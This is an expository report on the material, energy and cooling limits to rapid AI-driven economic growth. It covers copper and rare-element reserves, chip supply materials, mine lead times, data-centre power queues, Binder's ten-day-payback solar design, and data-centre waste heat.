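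## Minerals and materials

A growing industry still needs metal for its machines, power lines and buildings, even though more efficient chips need less electricity for the same work. Most of that metal has to come from ore, because an economy that doubles every year has far less old equipment to melt down for scrap than new equipment to build.

### Reserves and resources

A mineral's reserves are the ore that companies could mine profitably today. Its resources also include ore that may become worth mining later and deposits that geologists only suspect exist. The US Geological Survey (USGS 2026) describes reserves as a "working inventory", because companies measure new ore only as they expect to need it. Reserves can therefore grow even as companies mine them. The world had about 280 million tonnes of copper reserves in 1970. Miners have since produced 712 million tonnes, and reserves now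 stand at 980 million.

*Copper* (Flanagan, 2026) puts identified copper resources at 1.5 billion tonnes and undiscovered resources at another 3.5 billion. Mines produce 23 million tonnes a year, so the reserves would last 43 years at today's rate and the full 5 billion tonnes more than 200. If copper mining instead grew at 0.59 per year, Binder's rate for an automated economy using today's methods, the reserves would last five and a half years and the full 5 billion tonnes a little over eight.

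### Falling ore grades

Costs would rise well before the copper ran out, because miners tend to take the richest ore first. In 1900 copper ore contained about 2% copper, so a tonne of metal took 50 tonnes of rock. Today's ore contains about 0.5%, and a tonne of metal takes 200 tonnes of rock. Mills crush the rock and separate out a concentrate that is about 30% copper, which smelters then turn into metal. Smelting costs the same whatever ore the concentrate came from, but the cost of digging, hauling and crushing depends on the grade:

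rock per tonne of metal = 1 / ore grade

Halving an ore's grade roughly doubles the energy and machinery a mine needs per tonne of metal. Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses this rule to estimate how much more capital mining would need as the economy grows. Nearly all of the 800 million tonnes of copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the economy's buildings and equipment would take about 800 million tonnes more. By then miners would be working ore with 0.37% copper, down from 0.5%, and each tonne of copper would need 0.5/0.37, or 1.4, times as much mining capital.

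| Mining capital per tonne, relative to today | Economy 2 times as large | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron and aluminium | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Copper | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Nickel | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Rare earths (for dysprosium) | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

The tenfold figure for copper is doubtful. An economy ten times as large would need about 7 billion more tonnes at today's usage, which exceeds even the USGS estimate that includes undiscovered deposits. Costs may also jump at some point instead of continuing to rise gradually. The geologist Brian Skinner argued in 1976 that below a grade of about 0.1%, copper no longer forms separate mineral grains that a mill can pick out. Its atoms are instead held within ordinary rock, which would have to be broken down chemically to extract them. This would take an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

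Manufacturers could switch from copper to aluminium long before copper mining reached Skinner's barrier, the ore grade below which copper is dispersed through ordinary rock and takes far more energy to extract. For the same current, an aluminium conductor is thicker than a copper one but weighs half as much, and most overhead power lines already use it. Motors and transformers wound with aluminium are about 1.3 times as large as those wound with copper. Aluminium makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust and has no equivalent barrier, so the main constraint is the electricity for smelting, about 15 megawatt-hours per tonne.

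Dysprosium, which helps the strong magnets in electric motors withstand heat, is hard to replace. It occurs mixed with other rare earths in fixed proportions, so miners would have to process 50 to 100 tonnes of material for each tonne of dysprosium they wanted. Ferrite magnets contain no rare earths but store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy. One zone of the Pacific seabed holds about twice as much nickel as the reserves on land. No company had mined it commercially by 2025, mainly because international rules were unfinished.

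### How much costlier mining slows growth

To test the effect on the whole economy, Binder assumed that each mining industry needs more capital and recalculated the maximum growth rate. Before this change, the maximum was 0.788 per year, assuming factories run around the clock and there are no construction lags.

| Capital needed for the same output | Copper, nickel, lead and zinc | Iron, gold, silver and other ores | Oil and gas |
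|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.786 | 0.779 | 0.730 |
| 5 times | 0.780 | 0.752 | 0.582 |
| 20 times | 0.751 | 0.643 | 0.233 |

Binder expects mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc to need two to three times as much capital over the first several doublings, and mining iron and other ores about 1.5 times as much. These increases would lower the growth rate by about 0.02 per year, which would add roughly eight days to a doubling time of ten and a half months. The effect is small because mining makes up only about 4% of the supply chain for new capital, and most of the metal in a fast-growing economy is steel. This estimate covers only cost, so it would miss a mineral that manufacturers could not get in time at any price.

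Oil and gas limit growth far more than metals do, partly because people burn most of the oil and gas they extract, while metals stay in use. The world has extracted 1,572 billion barrels of oil and could recover about 1,500 billion more. Binder estimates that doubling the economy's capital would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, including the fuel burned during that growth. Growing it fivefold would take at least 2,500 billion, which is more than remains. Gas could support perhaps eight- to tenfold growth. Coal could last much longer, but burning that much would be catastrophic for the climate.

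### Elements for a solar build-out

Replacing fossil fuels with solar power would shift demand to other elements. Binder calculated how much of each element a solar power system would need if it used thin plastic panels designed to be quick to make. The table gives the amounts in millions of tonnes. The smallest system, 18 terawatts (TW), would roughly match the world's present energy use, and the largest, 6 petawatts (6,000 TW), would cover all land. The last column shows each element's reserves divided by the amount needed per terawatt.

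| Element | 18 TW | 100 TW | 1 PW | 6 PW | Reserves | Reserves run out at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.06 | 0.31 | 3.1 | 18.3 | at most 0.19 | 60 TW |
| Iodine | 1.6 | 9.1 | 90.8 | 541 | 6.3 | 70 TW |
| Tin | 0.22 | 1.2 | 12.4 | 73.9 | 6.0 | 490 TW |
| Nickel | 4.7 | 25.9 | 259 | 1,546 | 140 | 540 TW |
| Copper | 15.9 | 88.4 | 884 | 5,269 | 980 | 1.1 PW |
| Lead | 1.1 | 6.1 | 60.6 | 361 | 95 | 1.6 PW |
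| Iron | 495 | 2,751 | 27,512 | 163,971 | 87,000 | 3.2 PW |
| Zinc | 0.38 | 2.1 | 21.0 | 125 | 240 | beyond 6 PW |

Caesium and iodine run out first, somewhat below 100 TW. Running every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 GW, so even 60 TW could in principle support 2,000 times that load, or 11 doublings.

The rate of production would become a problem much sooner. *Iodine* (Schnebele, 2026) puts world output, excluding the United States, at about 34,000 tonnes a year. At that rate, producing the iodine for an 18-TW system would take 47 years, compared with eight months for the copper. The oceans contain about 90 billion tonnes of iodine, far more than even the largest system needs, but each tonne is spread through about 17 million tonnes of seawater. Some seaweeds concentrate iodine to as much as 0.45% of their dry weight, and they were a major source until 1959. At that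 concentration, a tonne of iodine requires about 220 tonnes of dried seaweed, close to the amount of rock needed for a tonne of copper.

Caesium has no comparable source. Its main ore is pollucite, and USGS's *Rubidium* (2026) reports that a mine in Zimbabwe exhausted its pollucite reserves in 2018 and one in Australia finished mining its economic ore in 2019. Moving to poorer deposits would mean a sudden drop in grade. *Global pegmatite-hosted lithium, cesium, and rubidium resources* finds that pollucite deposits fall into two groups, with typical grades of 2.4% and 0.035% caesium oxide, a nearly 70-fold difference. Rubidium can replace caesium in many uses but is no easier to obtain, according to *Cesium* (Tuck, 2026). Binder thinks panels without caesium should be possible. Ordinary silicon panels already do without it, though they take longer to generate as much energy as was used to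 make them.

Binder expects tin to become a limit near 1 PW, although the reserves in the table would run out at about half that. The difference may not matter much, since *Tin* (Friedline, 2026) describes the world's tin resources as extensive, though it gives no total.

Copper reserves would be enough for 1.1 PW of panels, and all identified resources would be enough for 1.7 PW, which would cover less than a third of the land. Reaching 5.7 PW would also take all the undiscovered copper, leaving none for motors or buildings. Binder's conclusion that copper would run short only after panels covered most of the land is therefore optimistic, although using more aluminium would relax this limit.

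### Materials specific to chips

Chip production depends on several materials that the world makes in small amounts, often in only a few places.

| Material | World output in 2025 | Main suppliers | Larger potential source |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-purity quartz | no world figure; about 100,000 tonnes sold by US producers | two companies at Spruce Pine, North Carolina | new Chinese deposits; synthetic quartz |
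| Gallium | 900 tonnes | China (99%) | aluminium ore already being mined |
| Helium | 190 million cubic metres | United States (43%), Qatar (33%) | known gas fields |
| Neon | 800 million litres | many air-separation plants | air |
| Krypton | 110 million litres | air-separation plants | air |
| Xenon | 12 million litres | air-separation plants | air |

Manufacturers melt silicon in quartz crucibles, and impurities in the quartz can contaminate the silicon. Konvoy's *Semiconductor's Reliance on North Carolina* (2026) estimates that two mines at Spruce Pine supply 70 to 90% of the high-purity quartz that chipmaking requires. Both closed in September 2024 ahead of Hurricane Helene. The storm destroyed over 30 miles of the region's only rail line and briefly raised fears of a worldwide chip shortage.

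Goodin (2026), in *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)*, reports that China has since announced more than 35 million tonnes of high-purity reserves. In early tests this quartz reached 99.995 to 99.998% purity, while Spruce Pine's exceeds 99.999%. Synthetic quartz could also be used, but it costs about $200 a kilogram, compared with up to $12 for natural quartz. Replacing all 100,000 tonnes of US sales with synthetic quartz would cost about $20 billion a year, a tenth of Nvidia's 2025 revenue. Chips use only part of that quartz, so the industry could afford the switch, but someone would first have to build plants to grow the crystals.

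Gallium is used in lasers, power electronics and some specialised chips. Most of it is a by-product of aluminium production, and *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026) puts the average gallium content of aluminium ore at 50 grams per tonne. Miners extract about 450 million tonnes of that ore a year, which would contain about 22,500 tonnes of gallium, 25 times current output. Refineries could not recover all of it, but they could greatly expand production without new mines. Export controls are a more immediate constraint. China banned gallium exports to the United States in December 2024 and suspended the ban for one year in November 2025.

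Helium supply is vulnerable to conflict too. In March 2026, Iranian drone attacks halted production at Qatar's Ras Laffan gas plant, according to The Oregon Group, a site for mining investors. Qatar had supplied about a third of the world's helium in 2025. *Helium and Rare Gases* (Goodin, 2026) puts identified helium resources at about 40 billion cubic metres, enough for two centuries at today's rate of use but only about eight years if use grew at 0.59 per year. Producers extract most helium from natural gas, so an economy that stopped burning gas might have to drill for helium alone. Users could also recycle much more helium, since few large-scale users in the United States recycle it today.

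Neon, krypton and xenon come from the air, so their supply doesn't depend on mining. Producing more of them takes more air-separation plants and the electricity to run them. War can still cause shortages, and the conflict between Russia and Ukraine has restricted supplies from both countries.

### From discovery to a working mine

Opening a new mine takes far longer than building a chip factory. *From Discovery to Delay* (Manalo, 2026) finds an average of 16 years from discovery to production for 232 mines and planned mines. The 203 already operating took 14 years on average, while the 29 still waiting to open will take nearly 30. In 16 years, an economy growing at 0.59 per year would become about 12,000 times as large.

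Construction accounts for little of this time. Crux Investor, using data from the research company S&P Global, divides an average of 16.3 years into three stages:

| Stage | Average length |
|---|---|
| Exploration and studies | 12.3 years |
| From the end of studies to the start of construction | 1.7 years |
| Construction | 2.3 years |

Companies also seek permits during the first stage, so geology explains only part of its length. Manalo (2024) attributes the second stage to arranging finance and construction permits. The Bystrinskoye copper mine in Russia finished its studies in 2011 but opened only in 2018, after several funding delays. Permits can cause even longer delays. Rio Tinto's Resolution copper project in Arizona, on land that Native American tribes consider sacred, may not open until the mid-2030s, about 40 years after its discovery. In Ecuador, protests led the government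 to revoke the licence for the Loma Larga gold mine four months after granting it.

Mine lead times, measured from discovery to opening, have grown, though less than some comparisons imply. Manalo's 2024 study, which selects mines by opening date, finds an increase from 12.7 years for mines opened in 2005–2009 to 17.9 years for those opened in 2020–2023. Manalo's 2026 study finds that mines still waiting to open will take five times as long as those that opened in the 1990s. This exaggerates the increase because the study includes only deposits discovered since 1990, so any mine in its sample that opened in that decade must have taken less than ten years.

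More money could shorten exploration. Mining companies spent $12.4 billion looking for metals other than iron in 2025, according to S&P Global's *World Exploration Trends 2026* (2026), and the share spent on entirely new areas fell to a record low. TSMC spends more than twice that total each year on plants and equipment. With robots and a larger budget, companies could drill many deposits at once, but they would still need each round's results to decide where to drill next.

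Even without delays from governments or lenders, building a mine on a deposit that geologists had already surveyed would take about 2.3 years. If the materials are added evenly over that time, they wait an average of a little over a year before the mine opens, which doubles the mine's effective cost at a growth rate of 0.59 per year. In Binder's test, doubling the capital for all metal mining lowers the economy's growth rate by only about 0.01 per year. Deep deposits would take longer. Resolution's ore lies about a kilometre underground, and Manalo expects its construction to be slower than average. Most of the extra metal in the first few years of a boom would therefore have to come from existing mines and already explored deposits.

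## Energy supply

Metals would limit a solar-powered economy only once it was several times the size of today's economy. Electricity supply was already delaying data centres in 2026, mostly because developers could not get enough power to a particular site in time.

### What data centres use now

The world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or trillion watt-hours) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. They drew 55 gigawatts on average and accounted for about 1.7% of total world consumption, which was 28,600 TWh (IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*). The IEA expects them to use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the total.

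AI data centres' electricity consumption rose 50% in 2025, and the IEA expects it to triple by 2030. That is growth of about 25% a year, whereas Epoch AI finds that AI's power requirements have been doubling annually. The figures differ partly because Epoch AI counts capacity while the IEA estimates the electricity used, and partly because the IEA expects shortages of chips and energy equipment to slow growth.

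Data centres in the United States used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, expect them to use 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8%, with a range of 521 to 843 TWh. They multiply expected server shipments by the power each server draws, and do not model whether the grid can deliver that much power. Their largest uncertainty is how busy the servers that answer users' requests will be. If those servers run at 30% of capacity instead of 20%, and also draw more power when idle, the 2030 figure rises by a fifth. *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026), by the electricity research institute EPRI, gives a similar range of 9 to 17% of US electricity. Data centres already accounted for half of the growth in US electricity demand in 2025 (Bove, 2026, *Half of all new electricity demand in the U.S. last year*).

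The insurance broker Howden calculates that power to US data centres has grown 19% a year since 2000 and grid capacity only 2%. Arshad (2026), in *A ‘mismatch in timing’*, presents this as one of the industry's biggest bottlenecks. The growth rates overstate the problem nationally, because data centres take about 5% of grid capacity, so 19% growth uses about another 1% of capacity a year, which is less than the grid has been adding. However, data centres cluster in a few regions, and a developer who wants power in one or two years may find that the local lines take much longer to build.

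### Queues, turbines and on-site power

Before a power plant or data centre can connect to a US grid, the grid operator simulates its effect on power flows and works out which lines and transformers need upgrading. The median wait for a power plant to connect rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026). Operators take requests in order of arrival and charge almost nothing for a place in the queue, so developers file speculative ones. Developers have withdrawn 72% of the requests filed since 2000, and each withdrawal can force the operator to redo the studies for projects further back in the queue. In October 2025, proposed data centres totalling 143.5 gigawatts were waiting to connect to the main Texas grid, whose record demand was 85.9 gigawatts, though many of these data centres will never be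 built.

Much of the wait for a grid connection is office work. For interconnection agreements signed in 2023, the median time from first request to signature was 34 months, before any construction. AI could do most of the studies involved, so this part of the delay might shrink well before full automation, but robots or people would still have to build the lines.

Some developers generate their own power. When xAI's data centre in Memphis opened in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid, so the company installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines. The research firm Cleanview found that a third of planned US data centres are meant to have their own supply, mostly from gas, according to E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*. But the IEA's satellite tracking shows that developers have started clearing land or building at only about a fifth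 of the on-site gas projects.

Gas turbines are scarce because orders rose 70% in 2025. A site without a grid connection needs spare capacity, because AI servers can change their power draw by more than half of their rated capacity within a second and the site has to keep running when a turbine fails. The IEA estimates that on-site gas plants need 30 to 70% more capacity than the demand they serve. At that rate, 100 gigawatts of turbines would support 59 to 77 gigawatts of data centres. The IEA expects on-site gas to power only 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030.

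### Is power the bottleneck?

Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025) argues that power problems will delay construction by months rather than years. US electricity supply stayed flat for decades, but so did inflation-adjusted prices, which suggests that the country didn't need more power rather than that it couldn't build more. To test this, Epoch AI assumes that US AI data centres will need 100 gigawatts by 2030, more than the 30 to 80 it projects, and looks for ways to supply that much.

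| Source | What Epoch AI finds by 2030 | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines | more than 200 GW from two manufacturers | buyers worldwide compete for them |
| Solar panels | 200 GW, enough for about 40 GW of data centres | nights, land and grid connections |
| Flexible demand | 76 to 126 GW | no one has tried it at this scale |

Flexible demand works because utilities build the grid to meet demand on the hottest afternoons, so much of it sits idle the rest of the time. If data centres cut their yearly consumption by 0.25%, all of it during the hours when the grid is most strained, the existing grid could serve another 76 gigawatts of data centres. A 1% cut would make room for 126 gigawatts. Google has already agreed to such arrangements in Indiana and Tennessee.

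Epoch AI's best argument is that the chips in a leading data centre cost about ten times as much as its power. If the price of power tripled, the two together would cost only 18% more, so a company that can afford the chips is unlikely to abandon a project over electricity prices. It can pay extra for small turbines derived from jet engines, which take 18 to 24 months from order to operation, instead of waiting 36 to 48 months for a large, efficient plant. In support of this argument, the size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since the middle of 2024, by Epoch AI's count.

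Turbines go to the highest bidders, but higher prices take time to increase production. GE Vernova and Siemens, two of the three largest makers, plan to raise their combined output from about 42 gigawatts a year in 2026 to about 54 in 2028. The IEA doubts that on-site gas is a faster way to power data centres at scale while turbines are so scarce. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh told Arshad that she expects 50 to 60% of data-centre projects to miss their developers' timelines of one to two years.

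Epoch AI is probably right that US AI capacity will reach 100 gigawatts by 2030. Anthropic expected the US to need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028, though it called meeting that need a significant challenge. But reaching only 100 gigawatts by 2030 would be a marked slowdown. Even if the United States had just half of the world's 30 gigawatts of AI capacity at the end of 2025, it would need fewer than three doublings in five years. If world AI capacity instead doubled every year, it would grow by 30 gigawatts in 2026, 60 in 2027 and 120 in 2028. The IEA's forecasts imply that the world's average electricity consumption will rise by about 130 gigawatts in 2027. By 2028, AI would therefore need most of the growth in the world's electricity, and after that it could keep doubling every year only if power systems grew much faster or other users gave up some of their electricity.

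### Diverting existing electricity

The second option has a simple limit. If the IEA's forecast is right, the world will use about 29,600 TWh in 2026, an average of 3,380 gigawatts. AI data centres would need about 60 gigawatts at the end of the year if they kept to their recent pace. The number of further doublings is:

doublings = log₂(share diverted × 3,380 / 60)

| Share of world electricity given to AI | Average power | Doublings from 60 GW |
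|---|---|---|
| 25% | 850 GW | 3.8 |
| 50% | 1,690 GW | 4.8 |
| 80% | 2,700 GW | 5.5 |
| 100% | 3,380 GW | 5.8 |

Taking 80% instead of 25% of the world's electricity would give AI fewer than two extra doublings of compute and would be far harder on everyone else. The 200-fold improvement in efficiency that Ho and colleagues consider possible with present chip technology would add nearly eight more, for a total of about 13.

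A single country could do the same. US power plants will generate almost 4,390 TWh in 2026, according to a government forecast reported in EconoTimes' *U.S. Power Generation Growth Set to Slow in 2027* (2026). Four-fifths of that is 18 times what US data centres used in 2024, or a little over four doublings. AI's electricity use could grow somewhat more than this, because the 2024 figure includes data centres that do no AI work.

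Diversion on this scale would probably require government orders. Arshad reports that researchers at Cornell University estimate data centres raised wholesale power prices by nearly 20% in the southern San Francisco Bay Area in 2025, when they used only a small share of the country's electricity. Existing power lines also run to today's customers, including the aluminium smelters and chip fabs that an industrial explosion would need. At one doubling a year, AI companies would need five and a half years to install enough chips to use 2,700 gigawatts. Diversion could therefore cover a single delay of several years in building power plants.

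### A solar system that repays its energy in ten days

After that, growth in computing power depends on how fast the power system can reproduce itself. Utility-scale silicon panels take about a year to generate the energy it took to make them, and Binder's input-output tables give 1.6 years once the rest of the supply chain is included. In Part 4 of his series, Binder asks how short this time could be if engineers designed the whole system for fast reproduction, using known physics and decades of engineering progress.

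The design starts from the energy needed to make materials. Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for turning ore into metal or oil into plastic, and industry is already fairly close to it. The best iron and aluminium plants use about twice the minimum, a ratio that has barely changed in decades. The energy needed per kilogram varies only by a factor of ten or so across most solid materials, but the thickness of a layer can vary a thousandfold, so the best way to save energy is to use less material.

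Binder's panel is a plastic film that robots would roll out across the ground and staple down, much as farmers lay plastic mulch. It weighs 100 grams per square metre, slightly more than office paper. Inside are two layers of perovskite, a class of crystals that absorb light so strongly that half a thousandth of a millimetre is enough. The upper layer captures visible light and the lower one near-infrared. Together they convert about 25% of the sunlight into electricity. A sunny site receives an average of 200 watts per square metre over day and night, and dirt, heat and wiring cost another fifth:

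200 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 40 watts per square metre

Making a square metre of panel takes 4.08 megajoules. At 40 watts per square metre, the panel generates this much energy in 102,000 seconds, or 28 hours. The perovskite accounts for only 7% of the manufacturing energy. Nearly half goes into the plastic sheets and more than a quarter into thin coatings of aluminium oxide that keep out moisture.

Delivering the power at all hours takes far more energy than making the panels. The next table covers a system that stores electricity for the night and transmits it 1,000 kilometres.

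| Part of the system | Megajoules per watt delivered | Days to repay |
|---|---|---|
| Panels | 0.154 | 1.8 |
| Cables, converters and transmission lines | 0.572 | 6.6 |
| Storage | 0.174 | 2.0 |
| Total | 0.90 | 10.4 |

The panels need 1.8 days here instead of 28 hours because extra panels are needed to make up for losses in storage and transmission. The long-distance line, made of bare aluminium conductors on steel towers, accounts for more than half of the total. A higher voltage would allow thinner conductors but require taller towers, and Binder finds the best compromise at around 500,000 volts.

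Binder chooses iron-air batteries for storage. Charging turns iron ore into metallic iron, and discharging lets the iron react with oxygen from the air. These batteries return only about 55% of the electricity that goes in, compared with 85 to 90% for lithium-ion batteries. But three-quarters of an iron-air battery's weight is ore that needs almost no processing, and lithium-ion batteries need about ten times as much material for the same storage. Because the panels take so little energy to make, wasting some of their output is better than building more elaborate batteries.

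Distance decides whether storage is worthwhile at all:

| Transmission distance | Payback without storage | Payback with storage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 km | 1.7 days | 4.3 days |
| 100 km | 2.7 days | 4.8 days |
| 500 km | 6.7 days | 7.2 days |
| 1,000 km | 12.3 days | 10.4 days |
| 3,000 km | 43.1 days | 28.4 days |

Without storage, a transmission line from solar panels has to carry the noon peak and carries nothing at night, so it needs about 2.5 times as much conductor for the same average power. On long routes, the extra conductor costs more than batteries. Data centres could avoid most of this cost if they were built beside the panels, but the mines and smelters that supply the materials have less choice of location.

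An energy payback time of ten days is 35 times shorter than the year today's panels take. The gain comes from thin layers and from accepting that every component will last only one year, whereas a normal solar farm lasts 25. Binder doesn't count on better chemistry, which would cut the payback time further, to 3.4 days, if every material took only the thermodynamic minimum of energy to make.

Such a short life would waste little. If growth stopped and owners had to replace the entire system every year, replacement would take 10.4 days of output a year, about 3%. In a fast-growing economy, a longer life would matter even less, because by the time a panel was a year old, nearly all the power would come from newer ones.

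### Adding the factories and the waiting

The 10.4 days include the energy used to make panels, lines and batteries, but not the energy used to build the factories that make them. A factory that runs for decades spreads the energy used to build it over so much output that it hardly matters. But in an economy growing at rate g, the average age of equipment is only 1/g, which is 18 days at a rate of 20 per year.

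Binder lists 36 production steps and estimates two numbers for each. One is how many days of the system's output the step uses directly. The other is how long the plant must run before the energy passing through it equals the energy that built it. For aluminium smelting, the first is about 3 days and the second 16. Their product, about 46, measures how heavily the smelters weigh on growth. Tower fabrication adds 29, factories for silicon power switches 17, and all the steps together 154. With g per day, the payback time becomes:

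payback time = 10.4 + 154g

The highest possible growth rate is 1 divided by the payback time, which gives an equation for g:

g × (10.4 + 154g) = 1

The solution is g = 0.054 per day, or 20 per year. At that rate the payback time is 18.7 days, so the factories add almost as much to it as the system they build.

Delays in production and installation slow the growth of energy supply. Copper and nickel refining take about a week, but the design uses so little of either metal that this delay barely matters. Most of the energy used to make the equipment is tied up for a day or two while robots install it, and a solar field finished at sunset produces nothing until sunrise. Binder allows two to three weeks to build most factories and up to five weeks for the hottest furnaces, whose linings crack if they warm up too quickly.

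| What the estimate includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Energy to make panels, lines and storage | 35 | 7.2 days |
| The same, with time for processing and installation | 29 | 8.7 days |
| Energy to build the factories as well, but no waiting | 20 | 13 days |
| Factories and all of this waiting | 16 | 16 days |

All these figures assume that each factory stands next to its suppliers. Transporting materials, storing them or waiting for a truck would add delays, and most of the energy passes through two or three supply links before the system delivers power. A three-day delay at each link would therefore add six to nine days, which by the lag formula would raise the doubling time from 16 days to about 19. A week at each link would raise it to about 22. Binder finds that even with twelve days at every link, the doubling time would be about a month or less for all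 four designs he compares.

### Fossil fuels, nuclear power and nanotechnology

Today fossil fuels allow faster growth than solar panels. In Binder's tables, the present US power industry has a payback time of 30 days. At the physical minimum, fossil, nuclear and solar power would all repay their energy in days to weeks, so Binder rejects the first two for other reasons. (He rules out wind and hydropower because there is too little of either.)

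Fossil fuels are finite, and burning them would release enormous amounts of carbon dioxide long before they ran out. A fuel that would last a century at today's rate of use would last less than six months if its use grew exponentially at a continuous rate of 16 per year.

Nuclear reactors take a long time to build. Suppose a reactor could generate the energy used to build it in one month, but took five years to build, so that its materials sat unused for two and a half years on average. The lag formula then gives a growth rate of about 1 per year, and a doubling time of eight months. If robots built the reactor in one year, nuclear power could double in about three months, still several times slower than the solar design. Smaller reactors might shorten construction further. Data-centre operators have signed conditional agreements for 45 gigawatts of them, up from 25 at the end of 2024, according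 to IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025, even with tightening bottlenecks*. Binder expects fusion plants to take even longer to build than fission plants.

Forethought describes the last stage of an industrial explosion as nanotechnology, in which very small machines assemble almost any structure that physics allows. Living cells show that tiny machines can reproduce quickly. The fastest algae and photosynthetic bacteria double every couple of hours in good conditions, but they produce no electricity and cannot send energy over long distances.

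Binder argues that nanotechnology would not remove the energy and material requirements that dominate his solar design. A battery stores energy in chemical bonds, and breaking and forming those bonds during manufacture takes energy, however small the machines that do it. A wire needs enough metal to carry its current. A nanotechnological economy that stored power overnight and moved it across a country would therefore still need weeks to double. One that used power where it was generated would need no long lines, and the thickness of its solar panels would limit its growth. Binder can't rule out doubling times of several days in that case. Such an economy would have to find its raw materials and do its computing wherever the sunlight fell, which seems difficult for industries that now draw on mines all over the world.

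### How reliable is the 16-day estimate?

Several parts of the design do not exist as products. Two-layer perovskite cells have reached 28% efficiency in the laboratory, but no one makes them at scale. The battery needs a catalyst that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours, but Binder assumes it will last a year.

Fast growth makes component lifetime less important. At a growth rate of 16 per year, the average component is 23 days old, and only 2% of everything ever installed is more than three months old. Panels that failed after three months would therefore barely change the result. Panels that failed after one month would be a real problem, because about a quarter of those installed would already have failed. If the catalyst didn't work at all, using simpler ones would lower the battery's efficiency from 55% to about 50%.

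Weather may be a larger omission, because the batteries hold about 12 hours of average output, enough for a night but not for a cloudy week. Each additional half-day of storage would lengthen the payback time by about two days, though factories and data centres could instead slow down in bad weather.

The factory estimates are weaker than those for the panels. Binder had Claude work out the lightest plant that could perform each step for a year, and how long robots would need to build it. Most of these plants would take at least one-sixth as much energy to build, relative to what they process, as their industry's average today. The delivery fleet is the exception. It would take one-nineteenth as much as today's trucking, because Binder assumes it runs around the clock. When he uses the capital of today's industries instead, the system doubles in 32 days, not counting any waiting time.

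The boldest assumption is that a plant can be built in two to three weeks. If every plant took 168 days, like Tesla's Shanghai factory, Binder's formula would give a doubling time of about a month instead of 16 days. If factories were also as heavy as today's, it would be roughly eight weeks. Binder warns against taking the precise numbers too seriously, but because the energy is spread over many materials and components, an error in any one of them would not change the result much. His evidence seems to support a doubling time of a few weeks to two months, provided that robots can do all the work.

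Binder's solar design gives an upper bound on growth from only one sector, and other sectors could easily be slower. Today's machine-tool industry has a payback time of 29 days, so it could not double in less than about 20 days even if everything else were free. In Binder's model without the costs of human workers, making all energy free raises the whole economy's growth rate, before accounting for lags, only from 1.15 to about 1.5 per year, and at the higher rate the economy doubles every five and a half months. To grow as fast as the solar design allows, an economy would have to redesign its machine tools, vehicles, robots and chip factories as thoroughly as Binder redesigned the solar panel.

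## Waste heat on Earth

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat almost at once, because a chip stores no energy and moves nothing. A 100-megawatt data centre therefore produces about 100 megawatts of heat, which its operator has to remove from the building for as long as the machines run.

### From the chip to the air

In the newest AI data centres, water flows through metal plates pressed against the chips, carries the heat outside and returns cooler. An evaporative cooler sprays more water over the pipes, which removes heat as it evaporates. A dry cooler blows only air over the pipes, like the fan on a car radiator. When the weather is too warm for either, operators run chillers, which are large refrigerators that use electricity and so add heat of their own.

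Warmer cooling water reduces the need for chillers, because heat flows out of the pipes only if they are hotter than their surroundings. *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (Zhang, Masanet and Wang, 2026) modelled evaporative and dry coolers with weather data from 57 cities. If water enters the racks at 33 °C, evaporative coolers can work without chillers at least 99.5% of the time in every climate zone. Dry coolers need water at 49 °C to do the same. Nvidia's Rubin chips accept water at up to 45 °C, which is warm enough for dry coolers on 77% of the world's land. But hotter chips leak more current, which increases their electricity use. In San Francisco, computers and evaporative coolers together used the least electricity with water at 21 °C.

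Evaporating a litre of water absorbs about 0.68 kilowatt-hours, so removing one kilowatt-hour of heat this way takes up to 1.5 litres. Zhang and colleagues calculate that sites with evaporative coolers use between 0.38 and 2.63 litres per kilowatt-hour of computing, with the highest figures in hot, dry places. At their median of 1.2 litres, a one-gigawatt site would need about 29 million litres a day. Data centres can use a large share of a town's water. Google's used 29% of the water in The Dalles, Oregon, in 2021. If AI took 80% of today's electricity and cooled all its computers by evaporation, it would use about 29 cubic kilometres of water a year, less than 1% of what people withdraw worldwide. Companies can also install dry coolers, which use no water. Water therefore affects where companies can build more than how much they can build.

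Dry cooling puts all the heat into the air. Researchers drove cars with temperature sensors around four data centres near Phoenix, the largest of them 169 megawatts, according to Arizona State University's *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026). Air downwind was on average 0.7 to 0.9 °C warmer than air upwind, and at most 2.2 °C warmer. They could detect the warming up to about 500 metres away.

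An earlier satellite study had claimed much more warming, averaging 2 °C in the surrounding land and reaching as far as 10 kilometres. *New Study Challenges Data Heat Island Claims Around Hyperscale Data Centres* (Harper, 2026) reports on a newer study that makes this look implausible. The study used 13 years of satellite images of 12 data centres near Tokyo and found that clusters of them warmed the ground by less than 0.3 °C at night. By day, the ground was about 2 °C cooler than before, because the new roofs reflected more sunlight than the fields they replaced. Warming as large as the earlier study claimed would require 6 to 43 times as much heat as the sites can release. The Phoenix results are compatible with these findings because they concern air close to the exhaust fans.

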